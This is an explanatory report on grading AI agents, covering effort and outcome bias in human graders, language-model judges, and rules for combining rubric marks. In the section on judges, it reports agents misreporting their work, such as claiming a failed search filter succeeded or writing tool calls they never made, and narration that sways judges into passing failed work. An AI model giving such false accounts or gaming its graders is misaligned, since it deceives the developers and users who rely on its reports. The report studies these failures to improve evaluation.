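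Most of the case for mixed grades doesn't apply to agent evaluation. A discouraged pupil may leave school, but an agent doesn't need a generous grade to continue to the next task. The people who use its success rate want to know how often it delivers. Bowers's argument does apply, since a developer can learn something from how an agent worked, but that is a reason to report a separate process score alongside the outcome score.

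### Outcome bias

Graders can also make the opposite mistake, outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out even when the person who made it could not have known the outcome. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated this by describing medical decisions and gambles to students. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, although they knew everything the decision-maker had known. The students who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

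Suppose an agent books the flight a user asked for, and an hour later the airline cancels it. Marking down the agent's choice because of the cancellation would be outcome bias. People who have learned to avoid this error may be especially inclined to forgive the workbook run, because they don't want to punish the defensible decision to ask before deleting rows for its result. That reasoning is right for a process score, but a sensible decision to stop can't raise an outcome score.

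### When graders are most likely to credit effort

Visible labour has the most direct experimental support, since the Kruger experiments changed what people believed about the work while keeping the object the same. *Work More, Then Feel More* found a similar effect when people rated their own work. In that study, 35 participants wrote advertising slogans in either a high-effort or a low-effort condition, then rated them. The high-effort group rated their slogans 4.84 on average, and the low-effort group 3.95. When 24 independent judges rated the same slogans, the averages were 2.54 and 2.48, too close to count as a difference. Developers who have spent a week getting an agent to run may likewise grade it higher because of the effort they put in.

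It is less clear which part of an agent's work would impress people. Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) ran seven studies with 1,463 adults, who read about one person who had an idea for a product and another who carried it out. Participants thought the second person deserved more of the ownership and the money, largely because that person seemed to have put in more effort. Graders who judge agents the same way could favour one that edits the workbook over one that only explains how. But the agent that only explains can also leave a long log of searching and comparing, which could make it seem to have put in a lot of effort too.

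The claim about how graders behave when checking takes time is partly an inference. The armour experiment varied how well people could see the object, but nobody had to spend time or effort to get a better look. Shah and Oppenheimer's account suggests that graders will settle for a rough impression of the work when a clear one takes 20 minutes to get, but none of the experiments on effort tested this.

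Experiments show that graders disagree more when criteria are vague, which leaves room for effort to count. In one study that Brookhart and colleagues review, 73 English teachers graded the same essay, and their marks spanned 46 points and all five letter grades. In 1913, Starch studied why ten instructors disagreed when marking ten English exams. He attributed 2.1 points of error on a 100-point scale to the different weights they gave to elements such as content and form, and 1.0 point to some being stricter overall. Agreeing on a scheme can reduce the disagreement. In a 1924 study, 55 university students of education graded a pupil's arithmetic paper, and their marks varied less after they had discussed it and settled the points for each problem. The claim that vague criteria push marks toward effort in particular is still an inference. A 1935 study found that errors of format and usage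 affected teachers' grades more than the quality of ideas did, so graders may instead reward whatever is easiest to see.

Sympathy with the worker is the hardest condition to establish. Manke and Loyd changed only the pupils' sex in their profiles, and teachers were more likely to raise an F to a D for substantial improvement if the pupil was a girl. This shows that the worker's identity can change the grade, but not that sympathy is the reason. We can only guess whether people feel anything similar toward an agent that politely asks "Shall I apply this?"

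People may not credit an AI system with effort. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, considers whether viewers would dislike AI art less if they knew how much time and effort it took, since they may assume that AI is quick. If graders assume the same about agents, the effort heuristic would lower their opinion of AI output, and a long log might restore some of the credit. The review also notes that effort is usually a fair sign of quality in paintings and books. It is probably a worse sign in agents, which can produce pages of log with little work or fill them by repeating a step that keeps failing.

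The armour experiment would be easy to adapt for agents. Researchers could give two groups of graders the same unedited workbook, show one group the full log and the other a two-line summary, and compare how many in each group pass it.

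## Why language-model graders accept plausible work that failed

A judge model often grades an agent's work without access to the finished file. Developers give it the request, usually a rubric, and some record of the run, which normally includes the agent's own account of what it did. Some developers also give it the file or a way to open it.

A judge that misses a fault may never have received the evidence of it, because the record of a run can lose content before it reaches the judge. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines one pipeline with 30 runs, in which a program called a renderer turns the recorded run into text for the judge, which the paper calls a packet. The pipeline's automatic checks passed even though the renderer had lost required content and the checks did not cover everything they were supposed to. In a later test, a stand-in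 for the judge went on to read the packet from a build that had failed.

### Taking the agent's word for it

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges can tell whether an agent finished a task on the web. It uses 1,302 runs by four models, on tasks that include shopping, posting on forums and updating records in IT software. Six web-agent researchers decided whether each run had succeeded. A second annotator checked some of the runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

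Precision is the share of the runs a judge passes that actually succeeded, and none of the 12 judges reached 70%. The best, GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. Precision also depends on how often the agents succeed, so this isn't the share of failed runs that it passed. The mistakes were large enough to reverse the ranking of two agents on WebArena, one of the sets of tasks. Experts put the success rate at 42.3% for the GPT-4o agent and 33.3% for the Qwen2.5-VL agent, while the GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%. The benchmarks' own fixed checks made the opposite mistake and failed many successful runs.

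Lù and colleagues reviewed a GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found that it had often accepted the agent's account of its work. One user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but described it in its reasoning as the right one, and the judge accepted this. Another agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its explanation.

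The judge also passed runs in which the agent had claimed nothing false. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart, told the user which one it was, and stopped without buying it. The judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal. In another run, the agent found the travel time a user wanted but reported that the task was impossible instead of giving the answer. The judge passed that run because the time had been on the screen.

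Adding a screenshot of the final web page to the agent's reasoning and actions raised GPT-4o mini's precision as a judge only slightly, from 60.7% to 64.5%. These judges are all from early 2025 or before, so the rates are probably out of date, though the kinds of mistake may last longer.

False successes, where the agent claims to have succeeded but didn't, directly test whether judges rely on self-reports. Advani gave five judges 295 customer-service runs and tried five prompts. Performance was measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, after Advani removed the agent's closing message. The same judge scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, so missing information about the task was not the main problem.

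The judges also rated honest failures, such as the workbook run, as more likely to have failed than false successes. Both groups had failed, so a judge that checked the outcome would have treated them alike. Judges like these would be more likely to pass the workbook run if the agent had written "I've removed the 14 duplicates" without touching the file.

The records did contain usable signs of failure. Advani trained a simple word-frequency classifier on labelled runs, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on unseen tasks. Its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

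Advani reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps. They seemed to take a long, complicated list as a sign of success, which would amount to crediting effort. But every run in that comparison had failed, so a perfect judge that was equally sure of every failure would have scored 0.5. The best actual score, 0.537, is therefore little evidence of whether the judges were wrong.

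*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's narration but not its actions led language-model judges from 2024 and 2025 to pass failed work more often.

A newer judge gave credit for missing work even when it received the final files. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a test of 42 models on 233 tasks, Qwen3.5-VL-Plus graded open-ended work from the request, a summary of the run, the files and a rubric. Fixed rules flagged suspicious scores, such as points for an empty output, and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed them. The review found 143 scores above zero that the evidence did not support. In 86 of these, the agent had got stuck in a loop, and in another 20 it had apparently written out tool calls but never made them. The count leaves out any mistakes the rules missed.

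### Work that looks right

A language-model grader can see the whole deliverable and still overrate it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three language models the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a judgment on a case. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o had the exam's criteria and a correct legal analysis.

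The pass mark was 50 out of 100. The committee gave 37 points to GPT-4.1, 30 to Claude 4 Sonnet, and 8 to Bielik, a smaller Polish model. GPT-4o gave them 88, 90 and 85.

The two sets of marks were fairly close on language, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave all three judgments 8. The largest gap was on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every judgment 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. The models had misapplied the law, and some had cited articles that don't exist. GPT-4o also gave Bielik 15 out of 20 for the construction of its judgment, while the committee gave it 1 because the text read like an outline and lacked a complete header and signatures.

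Good prose also influenced the committee at first. Its members thought the judgments looked legally sound until they read more closely and found the faults. This was one exam with three scripts and a grading model from 2024, so it can't show how a current model would mark them. But the grading model had the complete text and a model answer, so missing evidence doesn't explain its lenient marking. It apparently never checked whether the citations supported the argument.

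Code is a better place to measure this problem because tests can show whether a program works. The most detailed audit is Faros AI's undated article *The effort halo*. Faros sells evaluations of coding models and ends the article by offering a demonstration, so it has an interest in showing that grading is difficult and that its own grading is careful.

In Faros's system, one model explores the code and writes a weighted checklist for the task. A second model, which Faros doesn't name, scores each patch (a proposed code change) from 0 to 1 against that checklist. The second model isn't told which model wrote the patch and doesn't run the code.

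Faros examined seven models' failed patches on 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks with tests. The judge's average score for a model's failures ranged from 0.68 to 0.87. Some of those scores may be fair, since a patch can fail because of one small mistake, and better models' failures tend to be closer to correct. Faros therefore narrowed the comparison to patches that passed none of the tests. One model's patches still averaged 0.86, although it had solved only 16% of the tasks. A model that had solved 33% averaged lower, even though its failures looked closer to working when Faros reviewed them by hand.

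A patch that passes zero tests may still be nearly correct, because one broken import can make every test fail. Faros found that such cases made up about 1% of the high-scoring failures in SWE-bench Verified, another set of tasks. That check did not cover SWE-bench Pro, where the 0.86 comes from.

The judge's scores also varied with the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with the Agentless harness and 0.47 with SWE-agent. GPT-4o's averages were 0.61 and 0.40, the same gap of 0.21. Faros attributes the gap to coding style, since the base model was the same. But a harness can also affect how well a model finds the relevant files and understands the bug. The failed patches included near misses as well as patches that passed no tests, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality.

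Faros first suspected that the judge was rewarding visible signs of diligence, because the models it overrated tended to write more comments, logging and error handling. To test this, Faros edited failed patches without changing the faulty logic and scored them again.

| Change to the failed patches | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Added neutral comments and comments that repeated the task | −0.009 |
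| Added comments claiming that the patch was correct and complete | +0.003 |
| Removed the model's own comments | −0.006 |
| Added logging, error handling and comments (Python) | −0.05 |
| The same additions in TypeScript and JavaScript | −0.07 |
| The same additions in Go | −0.03 |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero. In the Python test, a model added about nine lines of logging, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 patches. The edited patches' scores fell most on checklist items about staying within the scope of the task, and larger additions lowered scores more.

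The name "effort halo" is therefore a little misleading. Unlike the participants in Kruger's experiments, this judge did not change its scores in response to comments vouching for the work, and extra scaffolding made its scores worse. Logging also appeared in only about 3% of the real failed patches and error handling in about 10%, too rarely to explain a bias across nearly all of them.

Faros concludes that the credit followed the overall structure of the code, such as how a model divides up a problem and fits the new code into the old. It reached this explanation by elimination and ran no experiment that changed a patch's structure while keeping its fault, so the explanation could be wrong. The checklist might also be responsible. If it lists things that a broken patch can get right, a judge could apply it faithfully and still arrive at 0.86. Faros acknowledges that its results describe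 the checklists and the judge together.

The effect persisted when Faros changed the judge model and the scoring scale. It matters most when systems have similar success rates. Among four recent systems that solved between 58% and 68% of their tasks, average scores on patches that passed no tests differed by up to 0.10. A system that solved 60% had the highest average, and one that solved 66% had the lowest. The scores still distinguished systems with large differences in ability, but Faros now treats score differences below about 0.07, or roughly ten percentage points of success, as ties.

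Researchers were testing judges on attractive but wrong answers well before these audits. Zeng and colleagues introduced LLMBar in 2024 to test whether a judge can pick the response that follows an instruction despite what *VERA* (2026) calls "misleading surface cues". Scores depend heavily on the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, report that GLM-5.1 chose correctly on 90.0% of the 419 pairs. The largest Qwen3 model they tested scored 67.8%, and the smallest scored 46.3%, no better than chance. The adversarial part of the test is still hard for small judges. After training with the method in *VERA*, judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 65% and 70% on that part.

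Asking the same judge again helps little. When Yang and colleagues took a majority of five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes. Harmless padding in an answer swayed stronger judges less, but it still affected them.

### Newer judges, and judges that open the files

Judges from 2026 do well when checking one narrow criterion. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,458 cases, each pairing one criterion with a research report or the record of a coding run. They scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding runs. Measured against the final labels,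 human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding runs, so the best judges were about as reliable as people.

The coding cases may have been harder partly because they were longer, averaging about 49,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) compared with about 7,000 for the reports. The evidence in them is also scattered among tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. Every judge model that Peng and colleagues tested did worse on the coding runs when asked to check four or five criteria at once.

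One common mistake was to treat partial evidence as proof that a criterion was fully met. In an example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, a user asked an agent to paste a secret key. The agent rightly refused, but revealed a hidden rule in its refusal. The criterion required the agent not to reveal its hidden instructions, but the judge passed the agent because it had refused to reveal secrets.

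The other common mistake was adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. GPT-5.4 often did this on coding runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more likely to overlook missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was more permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict judge. So a judge's leniency on one kind of work doesn't reliably predict its leniency on another.

Some judges are not lenient. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a compressed version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small read 660 complete transcripts and rated how likely each run was to have failed. It gave the maximum failure score to 640 of them, including all 64 successful runs. The result comes from a single prompt, but it is a reason not to assume that every error in a judge's scores is inflation.

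If judges make mistakes because they read only an account of the work, they should do better when they can open the work itself. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on spreadsheets, presentations and other files that agents had produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. Practising bankers decided whether the work met each of 2,464 criteria. The researchers compared their own judge, Gandalf, which opens the files and can run code on them, with AutoRubric, which reads only the trajectory. When both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf was wrong on 9.2% of the criteria and AutoRubric on 11.1%.

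The gap is small, probably because the trajectory records the agent's tool calls as well as its description of its work. A careful judge can therefore see that the agent wrote a certain value or created a certain sheet. In the workbook example, the judge could see that the agent never made an edit. AutoRubric did worst on properties of the finished file that no single tool call shows, such as visual presentation (17.0% wrong) and accounting logic (16.2%). Gandalf was wrong almost as often on presentation (16.1%).

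Opening the files didn't guarantee good grading either. Agent-as-a-Judge, an earlier system that inspects files through a more fixed sequence of steps, misjudged 18.5% of the criteria when using Gemini 3 Flash. It passed about 36% of the criteria that the bankers had marked as unmet.

Gandalf's tendency to be too lenient or too strict depended on the model it used. With Gemini 3 Flash, it passed about 14% of the unmet criteria and failed about 7% of the met ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol, one of the two newest models in the study, it passed about 3% of the unmet criteria and failed about 16% of the met ones. GPT-5.4 also made Gandalf stricter. The other new model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the best overall score for identifying unmet criteria, though Dücker and colleagues ran it only once.

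So at least one judge from late 2026, with access to the files and a detailed rubric, is more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work. The agents in this test were Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5, which are older than GPT-6.1-Sol. Their faults may have been easier to spot than those of an agent as capable as the judge.

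## How partial credit adds up to a high score for an undelivered task

Even when a judge marks every criterion correctly, the total depends on how the marks combine. Suppose the ten-point rubric for the workbook task gives two points for understanding the request, three for finding the duplicates, two for the right formula, one for a clear explanation, and two for a saved file that contains the changes. The agent that stopped at "Shall I apply this?" loses only the last two points, so it gets 8 out of 10 for a workbook it never edited.

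An average over many runs hides the problem. If 100 agents all stop at that question, their average score is 80%. The average is also 80% if 80 agents do the whole job and the other 20 do nothing.

A pass mark may not help either. If the deliverable is worth a share *w* of the points, a run without it can still score up to 1 − *w*. Here the saved file is worth 20%, so the unedited workbook passes at any pass mark up to 80%.

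### Four rules applied to the same marks

Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if a run meets criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *w*ᵢ be that criterion's share of the points, so that the shares add up to 1. The ordinary way to combine marks is a weighted sum:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

The unedited workbook scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.8. Under this rule, credit for any criterion can make up for a failure on any other, including the saved file.

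Multiplying the marks removes that possibility. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, propose this rule for agent tasks whose output a program can't check directly:

score = ∏ *v*ᵢ

Multiplying the criterion scores gives the unedited workbook a 0, because one failed criterion makes the product zero. An agent that edits the file perfectly but doesn't explain the formula also scores 0, because the weights no longer matter.

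A gate applies the strict rule only to chosen criteria. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, *G* is 1 if the run passes every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise:

score = *G* × Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

If the saved file is the only mandatory requirement, the unedited workbook scores 0 and the edit without an explanation scores 0.9. For some tasks, the *Bank-World* code does this by subtracting a full point for each failed mandatory criterion, stopping at zero. Because the weighted sum can't exceed 1, one such failure always brings the score to 0.

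*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) grades programming tasks with gates, which set the score to zero, and milder "blockers", which only cap it, for example at 0.60. If the check for a saved file were a blocker with that cap, the unedited workbook would score min(0.8, 0.6) = 0.6. That is below many pass marks, but it would still raise an average.

A tree divides the task into smaller criteria, and those into smaller ones still. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-search tasks, labels each node in the tree as critical or non-critical. A node's score depends on the nodes directly below it, its children:

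- If any critical child scores less than 1, the node scores 0.
- If all critical children score 1, the node's score is the average of its non-critical children.
- If all critical children score 1 and there are no non-critical ones, the node scores 1.

One task in the benchmark requires five pieces of furniture within a budget. The agent can earn credit for each piece separately, but a failed budget check fails the node above it. In the workbook example, if the saved file is the only critical node, the unedited workbook scores 0. The edited workbook without an explanation scores 0.75 because it meets three of the four remaining criteria, which the tree weights equally.

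| Rule | Unedited workbook, good explanation | Correct edit, no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Product of all five criteria | 0 | 0 |
| Gate on the saved file | 0 | 0.90 |
| Cap of 0.60 without the saved file | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Tree with the saved file as the critical node | 0 | 0.75 |

The gate and the tree work here only because the strict condition applies to the saved file. If the rubric writer had made "finds the duplicates" the critical node instead, the unedited workbook would have scored 0.75, because it fails only one of the other four criteria.

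### What failed runs score in practice

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang et al., 2026) compares rubric scores with actual success on long biology tasks. Agents receive raw single-cell data, such as measurements of gene activity in individual cells, and must reach a specific scientific conclusion. Seventeen pairings of a model and a harness each attempted 21 tasks, normally three times per task, for 1,068 completed runs. A run passes the endpoint check only if its structured answer exactly matches the reference. Four judge models also scored the trajectories against rubrics of "chokepoints", the steps on which each analysis depends.

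Of the 1,068 runs, 125 (11.7%) passed, but 1,066 had a rubric score above zero. Passing runs averaged 75.9% on the rubrics, and failed runs averaged 58.7%. The average over all runs was therefore about 61%, roughly five times the pass rate.

The rubric scores partly predicted success, since a randomly chosen passing run outscored a randomly chosen failed one about 77% of the time. The correlation with success was only 0.29, but correlations with a rare yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so 77% is the fairer figure. Even among the 106 runs in the top tenth by rubric score, 59 failed and 47 passed.

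Many agents got parts of an analysis right but drew the wrong conclusion from them. In one task, agents had data from embryos containing both human and monkey cells, and had to decide whether a single family of signals dominated the communication between them. Only 2 of 50 runs passed. Agents often found the signals but then named the largest family, even though none clearly dominated.

The four judges agreed closely. The average correlation between two judges was 0.90, and their scores for the same run differed by 7.6 percentage points on average. This agreement doesn't show that they used the right standard, because graders who share a wrong standard will also agree. All four were scoring the intermediate steps rather than the conclusion.

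Adding more judges wouldn't strengthen the link with success. If four judges correlate at 0.90, a standard formula in test theory puts the reliability of their average at (4 × 0.90) / (1 + 3 × 0.90), or 0.97. Correcting the 0.29 correlation with success for the remaining noise still gives 0.29 after rounding.

Diks and colleagues warn that the endpoint check can be wrong too. The same data can support several valid claims, and an exact match rejects any that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate. So some of the 943 failed runs may have reached a sound conclusion, and the rubric scores may be fairer to those runs than the pass rate. The researchers keep pass or fail as the benchmark score and use the rubrics only to diagnose where an analysis went wrong.

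Phone tasks show a similar gap. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 133 tasks across 26 apps on a simulated iPhone. A single judge model read each complete run, and both decided whether the agent had achieved the goal and marked the run on an average of 8.4 criteria. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, met 81% of the criteria on average but passed only 52% of the tasks.

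The judge's two kinds of verdict were consistent. For each model, the share of tasks on which it met every criterion was within about 2.3 percentage points of its pass rate. The difference between 81% and 52% therefore comes almost entirely from how the marks combine. If Opus's passing runs scored close to 100%, its failed runs must have averaged about 60%.

In a failure that closely resembles the workbook run, GPT-5.4 was supposed to book a ride. It reported the fare and arrival time correctly, then stopped at the "Request" button without confirming the booking, and scored 0.80. Jang and colleagues call a run a premature stop if the agent quits early with a score of at least 0.67. Such runs made up 23% of 422 failures by five leading models.

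Four human graders produced the same kind of gap on 128 Opus runs, passing 35.2% of them but giving an average rubric score of 0.70. The judge that read complete runs wrongly credited 79 of nearly 1,100 criteria and wrongly failed 69.

A step-by-step version of the judge was more lenient. It looked at one screenshot at a time and credited a criterion if any step seemed to meet it. Its average score was 0.83, and it wrongly credited 188 criteria. The any-step rule probably explains part of this, because each extra step is another chance to credit a criterion by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly credits a criterion on 1% of screenshots, independently each time. Over 34 steps, about the average for Opus, it would wrongly credit that criterion 29% of the time. The rule also keeps the credit when an agent does something right and later undoes it.

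### The dispute over zeroing the score

Researchers disagree about how much one failure should lower a score. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) started from the *Mind2Web 2* tree for the 120 PowerPoint tasks in *PPT-EVAL* but found that it often gave no credit for real progress. One task was to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. An agent added a circle for it but put the circle in the wrong place and didn't update the related timeline. The *Mind2Web 2* rule would give this attempt 0, the same as leaving the slide unchanged.

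Their replacement uses *C*, the average score of the critical children, and *N*, the average score of the non-critical ones:

score = max{0, *C* − 0.3 × (1 − *N*)}

Failing every non-critical criterion lowers the score by at most 0.3, and failing a critical one lowers *C* but doesn't reduce the score to zero. If all the children are critical, the score is their average.

This rule changes what "critical" means. If a rubric writer marked all five workbook criteria as critical, the unedited workbook would score 0 under the *Mind2Web 2* rule and 0.8 here. If only the duplicates, the formula and the saved file were critical, the scores would be 0 and 0.67. If only the saved file were critical, both would be 0.

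The PowerPoint benchmark mostly avoids this danger because its grader compares the original presentation with the modified one and ignores the agent's actions. An agent that explains a change without making it has nothing to earn credit for. When human annotators deliberately produced attempts that made no progress, the rubrics scored every attempt at zero. Partial credit here means that part of the requested change is in the file. Half marks would likewise be fair for a workbook with the duplicates removed but no totals.

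Rubric scores in the middle of the scale are less reliable than those at the ends. Gandhi and colleagues had annotators produce attempts at four levels of completion for 30 tasks and checked whether the rubric scores fell in the expected range. The scores did for 89% of the perfect attempts, 62% of those with significant progress and 44% of those with some progress. The researchers then fixed problems they had found in the rubrics, so the final versions are probably somewhat better, but a score of 0.6 is still less reliable than a 0 or a 1.

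*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to grading everyday tasks such as answering email and planning trips. A run passes only if it meets every criterion, including the safety criteria. This can be sensible because an average would let correct work make up for something like a leak of private information. Of 40,871 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 4,560 failed at least one safety criterion.

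The strict rule can also make agents look less capable than they are. One task asked for a restaurant that suited everyone's budget, diet and travel time, and for the names of the files that the choice was based on. In 846 attempts, agents chose the right restaurant 828 times but met all nine criteria only 220 times. Another 518 failed only because they didn't name the required files. Failing those attempts is defensible, since the user asked for the names, but a reader who sees only the 26% pass rate could wrongly conclude that the agents were bad at choosing restaurants.

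Requiring every criterion to pass also means that one overly strict error by the judge fails the whole answer. In a sample labelled by people, the *ShellBench* judge failed 16 of the 202 criteria that people passed, or about 8%. If such errors were independent, a perfect answer would pass all nine criteria only 48% of the time. The researchers balanced the sample by type of criterion and by verdict, so the true error rate may differ. Lenient errors matter less under this rule. The judge passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed, or about 16%, but a run that missed two criteria would pass only if the judge made two such errors. If those errors were also independent, that would happen about 2.5% of the time.

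*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit on 11 professional projects, such as a refinancing and a drug-safety report. Its rubrics give positive weights to requirements and negative weights to faults. A program adds up the points, divides by the total positive weight and scales the result to between 0 and 100. If the work has a fault that the project's rubric treats as fatal, the final score is zero.

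Two of the 77 final scores were zero, apparently because of such gates, and one of them affected the ranking. Kimi K3 scored 0 on the refinancing project and averaged 59.4 over all 11 projects, just behind Qwen 3.8 Max at 60.4. Any score above about 11 on that project would have put Kimi ahead, and no other system scored below 28 on it. With so few projects, one mistaken verdict on a gate could change the order. Gates matter less on a larger benchmark. In 3,495 runs across 100 tasks, Vrdoljak and colleagues capped 7.8% of the scores and set another 2.3% to zero, and removing those penalties would not have changed the ranking.

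Whether a score of zero is fair depends largely on how useful an incomplete result is to the user. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) includes a manufacturing task in which the agent writes a program for a cutting machine. If the program would cause a collision or gouge the part, the agent gets no credit for how closely the simulated shape matches the design. Nobody could safely run that program. By contrast, someone who asked for five furniture suggestions could still use three good ones.

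Some work is almost right but still unusable. In a financial project from *DeliverBench*, an agent using GLM 5.2 received a correction to a payment. It wrote the new amount in a change note but left the old one in the schedule used for later calculations. Under a rubric that gave points for recognising the correction, the agent would earn credit for the note even though the calculations would still be wrong.

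### When a partial score is useful

Partial credit can distinguish between weak systems that rarely finish a task. Four of the seven models tested by Vrdoljak and colleagues earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. Most of the points in this benchmark come from running the code, and an untouched repository must fail every criterion. The differences in score therefore reflect how much of the requested change works, and are much more informative than points for a sensible plan.

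Partial scores are also useful in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from differences between the scores of its attempts. If an agent has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, it meets all ten in only about 11% of attempts, and the product rule gives every other attempt zero. On harder tasks, nearly all attempts may score zero, leaving the model little to learn from. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their rule. A weighted sum gives more frequent feedback, but it can also reward an agent for stopping after the explanation.

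To diagnose a failure, developers mainly need the individual marks. In the workbook run, four passes and a fail on "saved file contains the changes" show what went wrong, which a total of 8 out of 10 doesn't. As long as the grader keeps the marks, developers can use the strict product rule for the total and still see how close each run came.

Partial credit misleads when people report it as completion. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* but earned full credit on only 26.6% of its runs. *Mind2Web 2* reports partial completion and success rate separately, and its best system scored 0.54 and 0.28. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, uses the same tree rule and also reports both.

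A pass threshold can make a partial score count as a success. Liu and colleagues report a pass rate for final project deliveries, counting any score of at least 75 out of 100 as a pass. Their fatal gates catch some serious faults before the threshold applies. With the same threshold but no gate on the saved file, the unedited workbook would pass with a score of 80.

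## When effort or intent deserves credit: blocked, impossible and ambiguous tasks

An agent can do everything right and still fail to deliver what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to order a printer cartridge. The shop's website may require a password that the user never supplied, the manufacturer may have stopped making the cartridge, or the user may own two printers that take different cartridges. In any of these cases, a good human assistant would probably order nothing and explain why.

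A grader that looks only for the deliverable gives this agent the same zero as one that ordered the wrong cartridge, which hides the reason for the failure. If a shop adds a login wall between two tests, the success rate falls even though the agent hasn't changed, and a developer may spend a week repairing something that works. A zero for stopping honestly can also encourage an agent to order a similar cartridge and not mention the difference. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that on long tasks, an agent that fails at the first step gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth.

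These are good reasons to record how the agent worked. But the user still has no cartridge, so the record needs two scores.

### How the Universal Verifier keeps two scores

The Universal Verifier, which researchers at Microsoft and the company Browserbase describe in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, grades agents that work through a web browser. It gives each run a process score between 0 and 1 and a separate yes-or-no outcome. It works in stages:

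1. A language model writes a rubric from the task alone. When an early version wrote and scored the rubric in a single call, it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the program keeps the most relevant few for each one. This way a decisive screenshot from the middle of a long run still reaches the grader.
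3. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots and drops any criterion whose condition doesn't apply.
4. A model scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's actions and text, then with the screenshots. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots win.
5. A model looks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the cart, and deducts points for them.
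6. A model decides the outcome, and another step lists what went wrong and where.

A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that apply:

process score = Σ points earned / Σ points available

In one task, the agent has to report the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, or say so if there are no flights on the requested dates. The rubric gives 2 points for running the search, 7 for checking whether direct flights exist and 4 for reporting the price. The agent found flights but earned only 1 of the 4 points for the price, so it scored 10/13. If there had been no flights, the price criterion would not have applied and the same search would have earned 9/9.

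An agent also loses no process points for failures it couldn't control, such as a login wall without credentials, a discontinued product or a fully booked restaurant. It does lose points for failures it could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one failed attempt. An early mistake is penalised only once. One agent wrongly decided that Timberlake was the longest surname in two boy bands (it is Kirkpatrick) and lost points for that, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. The outcome still counted as a failure because the user got the wrong person's net worth.

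The researchers set out how the two scores should treat common situations:

| What happened | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle outside the agent's control stopped it, and it said so | Success | Failure |
| The agent got round the obstacle and delivered a correct result | Success | Success |
| The agent stopped before a step it had no permission to take | Success | Success |
| The agent stopped before a step it had permission to take | Failure | Failure |
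| The request lacked information, and the agent asked for it | Success | Success |

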